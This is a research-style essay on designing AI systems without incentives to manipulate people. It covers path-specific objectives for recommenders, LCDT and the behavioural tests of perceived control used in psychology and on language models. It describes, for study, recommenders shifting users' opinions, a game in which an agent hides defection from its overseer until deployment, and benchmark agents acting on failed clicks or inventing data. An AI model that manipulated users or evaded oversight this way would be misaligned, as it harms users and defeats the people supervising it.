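Penalising harmful changes to users' opinions would require someone to write down which opinions are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable "delicate" if its good values are hard to specify and it is easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. Their examples include users' opinions and the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence on purpose.

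Their **path-specific objective** counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate variable. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where Z is the delicate variable, ā is a default action that the designers pick, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have had after the default. For later actions, the formula assumes the agent's current policy. In practice the designers would:

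- decide which variables are delicate, and draw a causal graph that connects them to the actions and rewards;
- forecast how those variables would develop under the default, ideally by simulating a policy they trust, or else by using a rule for how the variables usually change or freezing them at their present values;
- calculate the reward that each action would bring if the delicate variables followed the forecast, and train the agent on that figure.

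The forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

If the neutral post is the recommender's default, the objective counts one user in ten as roused whatever the recommender shows. With opinions fixed at that level, the polarising post is worth 0.35 clicks and the neutral post 0.40, so the recommender shows the neutral post. It gives up 0.20 real clicks per user, as the designers intended. The objective in effect deletes the arrow from post to opinion, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. The mistaken recommender also shows the neutral post, but unlike this one, it would switch to the polarising post if it learned what its posts do.

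The recommender's choice depends heavily on the default policy. If the default showed each post half the time, 35 per cent of users would count as roused and the polarising post would be worth 0.475, so the recommender would show it to everyone. In this example, the same happens under any default that shows the polarising post to more than one user in five.

The objective is also hard to estimate once an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose a post makes users more loyal, and loyalty affects both later clicks and later opinions. Clicks must then be calculated from the loyalty that follows the agent's action, and opinions from the loyalty that follows the default. No real user can have both, so no experiment can measure the result directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulator can compute it, and that designers without one need further assumptions.

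### An ice cream and a simulated audience

In the first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it expects no reward from the short route and takes the long one for 1.

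The researchers then made a tenth of this agent's actions random. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They regard this as the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent responds to a change in the person's position without trying to cause one. They also scored every agent by a standard it never saw, which subtracts 11 for a push. The ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the version with random actions 0.9.

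The second experiment reused the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues built to test context swapping. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build up loyalty. Their version of population-based training copied the recommenders that would have had the most clicks if users' interests had followed the forecast. In 100 runs, all three kinds of forecast reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully harming accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. Context swapping reduced the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate and eventually led to more drift.

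Some drift remained under every method. Even random recommendations caused it, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it shifts their interests faster whether or not it has an incentive to shift them.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The safer recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed is a simpler version of the same idea. It earns reward for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinion, which amounts to freezing the delicate variable. The recommender still has an incentive to get predicted clicks, so it should keep choosing posts that suit the user.

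The model has to predict what the original user would click on, without the influence of posts the user has read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it on its own. This removes the effect of a Monday post that prepares users for a Tuesday one, but it doesn't help in the running example, where the post changes the user's opinion before the same user decides whether to click on it. The polarising post would still get 0.60 clicks if offered on its own, so a recommender with this reward would show it. To get 0.35, the modeller would have to measure click rates separately for roused and calm users and average them, weighted by the original proportions of the two groups.

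A frozen model also goes out of date. If a television debate stirred up every user, the model would keep rewarding posts that suited them when they were calm. Refitting the model to recent clicks would fix that, but as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, it could also make the reward depend on the recommender's own influence again. A path-specific objective can start each forecast from users' current opinions, if someone can measure them.

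### Large effects without a motive

Suppose calm users click on the polarising post with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. With opinions held at their neutral level, the post is now worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 clicks, which is more than 0.40. The path-specific recommender shows it to everyone, and six users in ten become roused, as many as if rousing them had been part of the plan.

The recommender has what Carey calls an impact incentive on opinion, a concept that includes side effects, but it has no instrumental control incentive under the objective it trained on. Researchers define "incentive" in different ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence too, and notes that designs like this one depend on the assumption that side effects are generally milder than deliberate influence.

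Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "stable" if that assumption holds for it. They compare a stable but delicate variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people already withstand pushes in many directions. But they also describe a possible counterexample, in which the content that most interests a user, given their present views, happens to radicalise them. One such example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability seems hard.

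Removing an agent's motive to influence opinion is therefore different from removing its influence, and both differ from giving it a motive to keep opinion unchanged. The table compares four recommenders in the world where calm users like the polarising post. The last is penalised by the value of one click for each user whose opinion differs from their original one.

| Recommender | Motive concerning opinion | Post shown | Users roused |
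|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises clicks | Rouse users | Polarising | 60% |
| Path-specific, neutral default | None | Polarising | 60% |
| Maximises clicks, has only neutral posts | None | Neutral | 10% |
| Pays for changed opinions | Keep opinions as they were | Neutral | 10% |

The recommender that is penalised for changed opinions has a strong incentive to control what people think, even though it looks safest here. Suppose a debate has roused everyone, and a soothing post would return them all to their original opinions but get only 0.2 clicks. This recommender would show the soothing post to reverse a change it did not cause. The path-specific recommender would accept the users' roused state and show the polarising post for 0.80 clicks.

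### Deciding as if nobody would react

Designers using a path-specific objective have to name each variable they want to protect. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post from August 2021 or earlier, instead proposes protecting every decision that other agents make. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent deception, since an agent has little reason to deceive an overseer if it calculates as though its actions won't change the overseer's decisions.

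LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory." The agent learns as accurate a causal model of the world as it can, including how people respond to it. To choose an action, it finds every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last arrow in each path. It gives each of those decisions fixed probabilities, based on a prior guess about its own action, and then picks the action with the best consequences. The cuts apply only to that choice, so the agent can keep learning from what people actually do.

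Suppose the recommender treats clicking as the user's decision. It then cuts the arrows from post to click and from opinion to click in its model. The arrow from post to opinion remains, with a believed influence of 0.5, but the recommender no longer expects changing opinions to affect clicks. If its prior is that it shows each post half the time, it expects 0.50 clicks whatever it does. It therefore has no reason to prefer any post to another, including one that would rouse the user.

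The post acknowledges this drawback and says that an LCDT agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door. It describes simulating people as a more promising use for such agents. If a person takes one action with probability ¾ and another with probability ¼, an agent scored on matching the person's action picks the likelier one. The agent's choice doesn't affect the person's, so LCDT has no causal link to cut.

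The post also describes a game about hiding bad behaviour until nobody is watching. The agent can't tell whether it is in training, with an overseer, or in deployment, without one. Defecting ends the game and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating in training takes the agent on to deployment, where cooperating earns nothing. An agent that defects with probability p expects

p + 4p(1 − p),

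which is highest at p = 5/8, so an agent that fixes the best p in advance gets past the overseer three times in eight. An LCDT agent cuts the link to the overseer and is indifferent about what it does in training. In deployment, defecting pays. Since it can't tell the two apart, it always defects, and its developers find out during training.

Much of the discussion under the post was about whether an agent can know about an influence and still ignore it. One reader suggested that an agent might notice that people did Y in 90 per cent of the cases where similar agents did X, and so choose X to get Y. The reply was that the agent may well learn this, but the cut keeps it from using that knowledge in its decision. This holds only if the developers have implemented the cut faithfully. The cut also complicates measuring the agent's beliefs, because its choices imply that it has no influence on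 people even though its learned model correctly represents that influence.

Another reader objected that the agent's predictions would contradict each other. For example, an agent might think that a person flying a kite is equally likely to steer left, steer right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent considers burning the kite, it has to keep those probabilities, so it predicts that the kite will be gone and that the person will probably be steering it. One commenter answered that the agent could still do the calculation, but it would represent the person as miming, and its score for burning the kite might be worthless. Another accepted the inconsistency because it arises only at the moment of decision and leaves the learned model intact. The objector replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would expect its future self to act the same way regardless.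 I don't see how cutting links could solve this problem, because the cuts hide harm to the agent's ability to act.

LCDT also needs a causal model with the agents labelled. A detailed enough model might represent a person as a mass of neurons, none of which counts as an agent. The LCDT agent would then have no decision to treat as beyond its influence, and could look for inputs to those neurons that produced the behaviour it wanted. It could do the same to its own future self by altering a few logic gates in its processor. The post concedes that LCDT loses all its guarantees in such cases. One reply was that the agent should recognise the parts as belonging to an agent and treat the whole as beyond its influence, but the suggestions for achieving this are tentative. One is to teach it to see agents as readily as people do, who tend to see them even where there are none.

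Even with perfect labels, LCDT protects people's decisions but not the effects of those decisions. An agent could swap the wiring of two buttons, so that a person presses the button they intended and gets the result of the other. The reply to this objection was that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could catch it.

### Telling a successful design from an ignorant agent

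A recommender that never polarises might have a successful path-specific design, or it might lack information about what its posts do. The switching-point test can distinguish the two. The outsider runs it with the original probabilities, then tells the recommender that the polarising post now rouses nine users in ten instead of six in ten, and repeats the test.

| Recommender | Switches at, before the message | Switches at, after the message |
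|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mistaken | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Path-specific, neutral default | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The path-specific recommender should predict more roused users after the message and still switch at 0.35. A recommender that ignored all messages would also switch there, so the outsider needs a second check. If the message instead reports that a television debate has roused everyone, the path-specific recommender should switch at 0.80, because it is allowed to respond to opinions it didn't change. The agent in the ice cream experiment followed the same pattern. It didn't interfere with the person on the path, but it used the short way once the person was in the river.

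The outsider has to leave the neutral post's effect on opinions unchanged during the test. The forecast depends on that effect, so altering it would move the switching point even if the recommender had no motive to influence opinions. Someone running an adaptation experiment like those of Kenton and colleagues could mistake this shift for a sign that the recommender was trying to rouse people.

For an LCDT agent, the equivalent evidence would be that it accurately predicts how people react but never exploits those reactions. For example, it should predict that a person would open a door if it asked, and still not ask when the closed door reduces its reward.

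## Behavioural tests of perceived control in people and language models

Psychologists can't directly observe what a person or an animal thinks it controls, so their tests rely on behaviour: a rating, a price, a failure to act or a pattern of learning. Researchers have now given several of these tests to language models, but the same behaviour doesn't always mean the same thing in a model as in a person or an animal.

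### Rating one's control over a light

In the simplest test, a person has a button and a light. On each trial they press the button or leave it alone, and the light comes on or stays off. Afterwards they rate how much control they had, usually from 0 to 100, and the experimenter treats the rating as the sign of perceived control. The right answer depends on the **contingency**, which is the probability of the outcome after the action minus its probability without the action. Suppose someone presses on 20 trials out of 40:

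| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Didn't press | 15 | 5 |

The contingency is 15/20 − 15/20 = 0, so pressing made no difference. If the light had come on in only 5 of the 20 trials without a press, the contingency would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the recommender's influence on opinion. Contingency is calculated by the same subtraction as actual influence, but from observed frequencies. The two are equal, apart from chance variation, if nothing else affects both whether the person presses and whether the light comes on.

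A person who presses every time sees only the top row of the table. If the light comes on after 15 of 20 presses, the contingency could be anything from −0.25 to 0.75. Like the tribe that never skips its sunrise ritual, this person can't find out whether the action has any effect.

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments of this kind on students. When the button did nothing, students who weren't depressed still said they had control if the light came on often or if they wanted it to come on. Depressed students gave more accurate ratings, a result that became known as "depressive realism".

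Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports that a later attempt to repeat the depressive realism finding cast doubt on it. One of the original researchers objected that the new team had repeated only the second of the four experiments, the one with the least robust results. She also said the claim that depressed people perceive the world more accurately is too broad. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* reports that the effect depended on how participants responded, and appeared only when they chose between pressing and not pressing.

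*Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports that depressed patients gave lower ratings of control across the board. Those ratings looked accurate when the button did nothing, but largely because the patients had applied the wrong rule to poor information. More generally, anyone who always gives low ratings will be right when the contingency is zero. To show that people can detect control, an experimenter also needs trials in which they have some, and their ratings must be higher in those trials.

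### Games of chance

In 1975 Ellen Langer defined the **illusion of control** as expecting more personal success than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked, on average, more than four times as much to sell it as people who had been handed one. The asking price is an indirect measure of perceived control, because a person may grow fond of a ticket without thinking it more likely to win.

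Langer thought people feel overconfident when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) lists the features she identified: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

People may also value control for its own sake. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2022) let participants either choose for themselves or carry out an action a computer had selected, and participants often preferred to choose. This preference may be another sign of perceived control, but someone can enjoy choosing without expecting a better result.

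### Learned helplessness

Animals can't give ratings or name prices, so experimenters observe their later behaviour. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the classic experiment, which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They held pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave them electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its "yoked" partner received the same number of shocks, of the same length, but pressing its panel did nothing.

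A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could end the shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs whose panel had worked learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked before. Most of the yoked dogs never learned to escape.

Seligman and Maier called this **learned helplessness** because they thought the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they revised their account. They now think that passivity is an animal's default response to shocks it can't control, and that the dogs with a working panel had learned to overcome it. The dogs' behaviour fits both accounts, but a passive dog believes that its influence is zero only on the original one, since on the revised account it may have learned nothing about its influence.

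Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that yoking has its own flaw. Each shock ends when the dog in control presses its panel, so the timing suits that dog's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias, because the two animals in each pair are different individuals.

### Inferring whether outcomes are controllable

Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan suggested in 2009 that helplessness could be a prior belief about how much actions achieve. An animal that forms this belief in a harness could still hold it in a new box and give up before trying anything. To study such beliefs, experimenters need a task in which people must work out whether their actions have any effect.

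One way to test whether you control an outcome is to predict it twice, once ignoring your own action and once using it, and compare the errors. Suppose the recommender shows a polarising post to half its users and a neutral post to the other half. A prediction that ignores the post gives every user a 0.35 chance of becoming roused, and its average squared error is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. A prediction that uses the post gives a 0.6 chance after the polarising post and 0.1 after the neutral one. Its average squared errors for the two groups are 0.24 and 0.09, or 0.165 overall. The improvement of 0.0625 is evidence of control, and it would disappear if both posts had the same effect.

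Romain Ligneul and colleagues reported in 2022 that people seem to make this sort of comparison. Participants explored a game in which the next event sometimes depended on their action and sometimes did not, and they occasionally had to predict what would follow an action. A player who predicts different results for different actions in the same situation is treating the game as controllable. After inescapable stress, people tended to underestimate how controllable the game was.

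This test comes closest of the human tests to the definition of believed influence, because an experimenter can subtract the outcome a person predicts under one action from the outcome they predict under another. A high rating or asking price may reflect mood or attachment, and neither shows which outcome the person expects from each action.

### Good news after a free choice

How people learn from their successes and failures may also reveal whether they feel in control. A player with two slot machines can keep an estimate V of what each one pays, and correct it after every play:

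new V = V + α × (payout − V).

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves in response. Researchers fit this formula to people's choices with one learning rate for pleasant surprises and another for unpleasant ones. The rate for pleasant surprises is usually higher, so good news changes people's estimates more than bad news does.

In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020) had people choose freely on some trials and follow an imposed choice on others. People learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones after free choices, but not after forced ones. When they also saw what the option they had rejected would have paid, they learned more from bad outcomes for that option than from good ones. They seemed to give more weight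 to outcomes that made their own choice look right.

The École normale supérieure's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* links the result to how controllable people think their environment is. On this reading, the gap between the two learning rates is a sign of perceived control. But a slot machine pays out at the same rate whoever picks it, so a player could have the same beliefs about what each machine does in both conditions and still learn differently when the choice was their own.

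There are other reasons to learn more from free choices. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* found higher learning rates after free choices than after instructed ones. It mentions the illusion of control, and also points out that people who choose for themselves can pick the most informative action.

### Slot machines for a language model

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave games like these to Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. The prompt described four casinos with two machines each, listed the results of earlier plays and asked for the next choice. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying 50 cents, and otherwise paid nothing.

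Over 50 runs of 96 plays each, the learning rates that best fitted the model's choices averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. If the model's estimate for a machine were 25 cents, a win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it to 22.5 cents. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

Read literally, these rates imply some very wrong beliefs. For a machine that pays out with probability p, and that the model keeps playing, the estimate would settle at an average of

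0.50 × 0.87p / [0.87p + 0.10(1 − p)] dollars.

The worse machines would appear to be worth 37 cents a play, about three times their true value of 12.5 cents. The better machines would appear to be worth 48 cents instead of 37.5. The better machines would still appear more valuable, so a player with these estimates could do fairly well, and Claude 1.3 did improve with practice.

Schubert and colleagues tested agency in a separate experiment with 24 runs. In half the blocks, the model's own plays alternated at random with plays that the prompt attributed to "someone else". The learning rates for the model's own plays were 0.35 after good news and 0.08 after bad. For the other player's, a formula with a single learning rate gave the best account of the choices, so there was no sign of asymmetry. (The method for comparing formulas penalises extra learning rates. It shows that the data didn't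 justify a second rate, which is slightly weaker than showing that the two were equal.)

The model's plays differed from the other player's in more than who controlled them. The prompt said that the other player's points wouldn't count towards the model's total. The other player also used both machines equally often, whereas the model could favour one. Either difference might have changed how the model used the results, so we can't conclude that it treated only its own plays as within its control.

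The researchers' next experiment makes the asymmetry even harder to interpret. They trained transformer networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in randomly generated games of this kind, which produces players close to the best possible statistical learner. These networks did better than both Claude and people but showed the same patterns. They learned more from good news about their own choices, more from bad news about the machine they had rejected, and equally from both when the choice was forced. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is rational in these games and may not be a bias.

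If an excellent player shows the asymmetry, the asymmetry can't be a sign that a player overestimates its control. Researchers estimate the learning rates by fitting a formula to the player's choices, so a player who sensibly stays with a good machine after one loss will look as though it ignored the loss. A habit of repeating earlier choices, like the one Schmied and colleagues found in the smallest Gemma 2 model, would look similar. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process might cause the pattern.

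The contrast between "you" and "someone else" could still be informative if the researchers showed a model the same record twice, with the same payouts and the same effect on its total, and changed only the name of the player. Kumaran and colleagues did something close to this when they told Gemma 3 that its own earlier answer had come from another model. Even then, a difference would show that the model treats its own choices as special, but not how much influence it thinks they have.

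### Judging a medicine from other people's records

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the button-and-light test to a medical setting. They wrote 1,000 sets of patient records with zero contingency. Each set covered 20 to 100 patients and showed whether each patient had the treatment and whether they recovered. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. By the usual standard for this test, the right answer is 0.

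| Model | Average rating | Answered 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | Never |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

In one of the printed sets of records, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who didn't. (The paper's summary of this example gives a recovery rate of 80 per cent for both groups, but either way the two rates are equal, so the contingency is zero.) The list begins with the 13 treated patients who recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest testing whether an opening like this raises the ratings.

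An earlier paper with the same title, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), describes two roles people can take in the test. In the active role they decide on each trial whether the possible cause is present, and in the passive role they only watch. The models in this experiment had the passive role. Their ratings were about a medicine that someone else gave to another person, so they can't show what a model believes about its own actions.

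The format may also have pushed the ratings up. The instructions defined 50 as "quite effective", asked for a number and forbade any explanation, so the models had no room to work out the two recovery rates. Claude's median rating was exactly 50, so half or more of its answers could have come from settling on the middle of the scale. The researchers warn that models may avoid extreme answers. They had no human participants to compare the models with.

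The 2024 paper shows how much the format can matter. In it, the same three models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. When prompted to write as journalists, Claude claimed or suggested a causal link in 17.5 per cent of its headlines, compared with 28.9 per cent for Gemini and 35.4 per cent for GPT-4o mini. An earlier study had found a rate of 22 per cent in press releases written by people. By this measure Claude was less prone to causal illusions than people, although its ratings of the medicines looked badly biased.

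Carro and colleagues interpret their 2025 results as support for the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding it. I think that goes too far, because every set of records had zero contingency. A model that answers 50 to everything would get the same score in this experiment as one that answers 50 when the contingency is zero, 75 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 1, although the second clearly uses the records. The researchers suggest testing positive and negative contingencies next, and letting the models reason before they answer. Both changes seem essential, and current models that can reason first might well do the division needed to calculate the contingency.

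To measure perceived control, an experimenter would also have to put the model in the active role. The model would decide which patients get the medicine, see what happens, and predict the next patient's chances with and without it. The medicine would work half the time. The difference between the two predictions would estimate how much influence the model believes it has. A second copy of the model could read the same records as an observer and predict the same patient's chances, and any gap between the copies' estimates would come from having acted.

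### Imagining being in charge

Malberg and colleagues asked models about their own chances of success, but only in imaginary situations. They tested 20 language models for 30 cognitive biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. In the test for the illusion of control, an organisation has just hired the model to supervise a business activity that typically succeeds half the time. The prompt may add one of Langer's features: the model competes against others, can run the activity however it likes, knows it very well or will be deeply involved. The model then estimates its own chance of success, and any answer above 50 per cent counts as an illusion of control.

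GPT-4o was only mildly optimistic, scoring 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. By comparison, a model whose answer was always 60 per cent would score 0.17 on the paper's standard formula.

The model's optimism may not have been a mistake, either. Langer's buyers were mistaken because nobody can pick a lottery ticket skilfully, but a manager who knows an activity very well might really succeed more often than the typical manager, and nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise. The published score also averages over all versions of the prompt, including the one with no added feature, so it doesn't show whether Langer's features made the model more confident.

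Other researchers have asked language models to act out helplessness. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put 20 language-model agents through a human version of the experiment, with noise instead of shocks. One group believed that outcomes depended on their own actions, and the other that outcomes depended on outside factors. In an extended version with a more extreme loss of control, the agents failed to escape on 60.6 per cent of trials. Because the developers had built the agents to imitate human psychology, this resemblance to learned helplessness is better evidence that the imitation works than that the agents had inferred anything about their own influence.

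Researchers often induce a state in a language model by describing it to the model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) reviewed 25 studies of emotion and psychopathology in language models. Fourteen used this method, and two more combined a description with real consequences. A person who has spent an hour pressing a disconnected button has evidence that it does nothing, but a model that reads "you have no control" has only an instruction or testimony, and a capable model may simply act as though this were true.

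A model's training data also includes accounts of the original experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes 41,904 trials of language-model agents in adapted versions of classic psychology experiments. Some of the human effects appeared only if the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence giving the agent a persona could remove one effect, weaken another and reverse a third. An agent that behaves helplessly in a familiar experiment may therefore be reproducing the published result. Carro and colleagues tried to limit the role of prior knowledge by including invented diseases and drugs, such as a medicine called Glimber, though a model could still recognise a famous test by its structure. Ratings for the invented treatments were, if anything, slightly higher than for real ones.

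### Identical copies with and without control

Schulz gave a model's answers real consequences during training instead of using descriptions. He made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. This also removed Church's objection that the two members of a pair are different individuals. In each round of a game, a copy answered A or B twice. One copy received a reward with probability 0.9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, a contingency of 0.8. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. A small penalty for starting with B represented the effort of pressing a panel.

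The copies with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies mostly learned to avoid the cost, much as the yoked dogs had pressed their panels less. Schulz then trained every copy on a new game. In all eight pairs, the copy that had previously had control learned the new game faster, and its expected reward was 4.0 percentage points higher on average.

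A third group of copies, which had received no rewards in the first game, helped to show whether having control was beneficial or lacking it was harmful. In the new game they learned about as fast as the yoked copies, while the copies with control beat this third group by 3.8 points. So the difference came mostly from a benefit of control, as the 2016 account of the dogs would suggest. The match isn't perfect, because the yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that had never been shocked.

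The copies with control had also practised different answers, and copies that merely trained on those answers gained most of the benefit. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both twins trained on the same answers, which he had written in advance, and received the same number of rewards. One twin's rewards always came after B and then A, while the other's came at random. The twin with consistent rewards learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points.

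This experiment is much better controlled than the one with dogs, but it doesn't show that either twin perceived control. In the second experiment, neither twin chose anything. Consistent rewards push a network's weights in one direction, while random rewards push them back and forth, and Schulz leaves open whether that alone explains the advantage. If it does, a system can behave as though it had learned that its actions matter without representing what those actions do.

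The experiment also revealed an effect of past control that an ordinary behavioural test of the copies' current answers would have missed. On two of the four versions of the new game, the copies with control started behind their twins but still learned faster. Schulz could predict this advantage from a simplified mathematical model of each copy's weights. When he gave both twins' models the same response to training and let only their starting answers differ, almost all of the predicted advantage disappeared. The effect of past control therefore lay in how the copies would respond to further training.

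A study with no yoked comparison is much harder to interpret. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes one in which trial-and-error agents stopped acting when trapped among punishing outcomes, which the researchers called learned helplessness. They compared these agents with agents of other designs, rather than with identical ones trained without the trap. Doing nothing may have been the best available policy, and an agent can stay still because it knows exactly what each of its moves would cause.

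### Carrying on after an action that did nothing

Language-model agents also provide evidence during ordinary work, because a click or command sometimes has no effect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what agents do after such failures. Many of its cases come from a simulated software company where an agent exchanges messages with colleagues. The researchers found points where the agent tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's. They replaced the screen that should have followed with the one from before the click, as if the click had done nothing, and asked a model for the next action.

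An agent that notices the problem can try again, wait or use another method. One that doesn't notice may send a message to the wrong person. In an example from the paper, an agent tells Mike about a problem with his password, then tries to open a chat with Mark. The chat with Mike stays on the screen, but the agent carries on and sends Mark's password to Mike.

Another language model, o4-mini, scored each response based on the agent's written reasoning and its action. It gave the lowest score when an agent carried on as if the failed action had worked. The table shows how often some of the models did this.

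| Model | Responses with the lowest score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% |

The rate fell from 55.1 per cent for the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 models to 37.2 per cent for the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much better than the versions before them. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents make this mistake.

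The figures are also approximate. On a sample of 160 responses from all parts of the benchmark, o4-mini gave the same score as human judges about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers counted some agents as hallucinating even though those agents had noticed the problem. One such agent couldn't get the chat program to work, so it decided to fill in its colleagues' roles and salaries with guesses.

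Unlike the medical ratings, these cases concern actions in the agent's own history, and the wording doesn't suggest that anyone is testing its sense of control. But in the simulated company, Llama 3.3 70B had produced the original runs, and the other models had to continue from Llama's actions as if they had taken them. They may have read "click on Mark" in the record and continued with what usually follows a successful click, which would resemble the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

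The agent reasonably expected the click to work, because buttons usually do. Its mistake was to keep that belief after the screen showed that the click had failed. These failures therefore show how poorly some agents corrected a belief about their influence, but not how much influence they initially expected to have. The agent might have misread the screen, ignored it, or read it correctly and continued with its plan, as gpt-oss-20b did when it correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. An experimenter could separate these cases by stopping the agent after the failed click and asking it whose chat is open.

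## Asking a model about its influence and checking the answer

A language model can answer questions about what its actions do, but its answer to the obvious one, "Can you affect users' opinions?", is hard to use. "Can" might mean "are you able to" or "are you allowed to". A yes gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect, and almost nothing that happens afterwards could prove it wrong.

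A better method is to ask the recommender for two forecasts of how likely the user is to be roused an hour later, one if a random draw picks the polarising post for this user and one if it picks the neutral post. The reported influence is the first forecast minus the second. An honest, informed recommender would give forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1, so its reported influence would be 0.5. An honest but mistaken one would give 0.1 both times, so its reported influence would be 0.

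The question has to include the fact that the post was picked at random. Otherwise, a recommender that normally picks posts to suit each user might treat the choice of post as a clue about this user.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the model pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the user becomes roused and 0 otherwise. If it believes the probability is q and reports p, it expects a penalty of

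q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. A model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes.

An experimenter who assigns the posts at random can check both forecasts. For users who get the polarising post, the informed recommender's average penalty is 0.24 and the mistaken one's is 0.49. The extra 0.25 is the square of the mistaken recommender's error. For the neutral post, both have an average penalty of 0.09.

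This fails if the recommender chooses the posts. The mistaken recommender shows only the neutral post, so its wrong forecast is never tested. If the recommenders also try to reduce the penalty, even the informed one would show everyone the neutral post, because calm users are easier to predict.

Letting someone else choose doesn't help if that person relies on the forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert, who is paid for improving the forecast for the option the company picks, believes that solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and she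 earns nothing because she hasn't improved that forecast. If she instead reports 1/3 for solar and claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every action has some chance of being taken. Two experts who disagree only about an action that never happens would expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment could lead each of them to report a different belief. The market must also divide each score by the probability of the action. If the recommender's operators show the neutral post to one user in twenty, they multiply the penalties for that post by twenty. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally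 for every question if any of them might be graded and the ones less likely to be graded carry more weight.

The drawback is that someone must occasionally take the action that looks worse, which is acceptable for a few posts but not for deleting a company's database. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes avoiding this by having two predictors compete for a fixed total score. Honest forecasting is then their best strategy even if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes through their predictions, even where the environment rewarded it.

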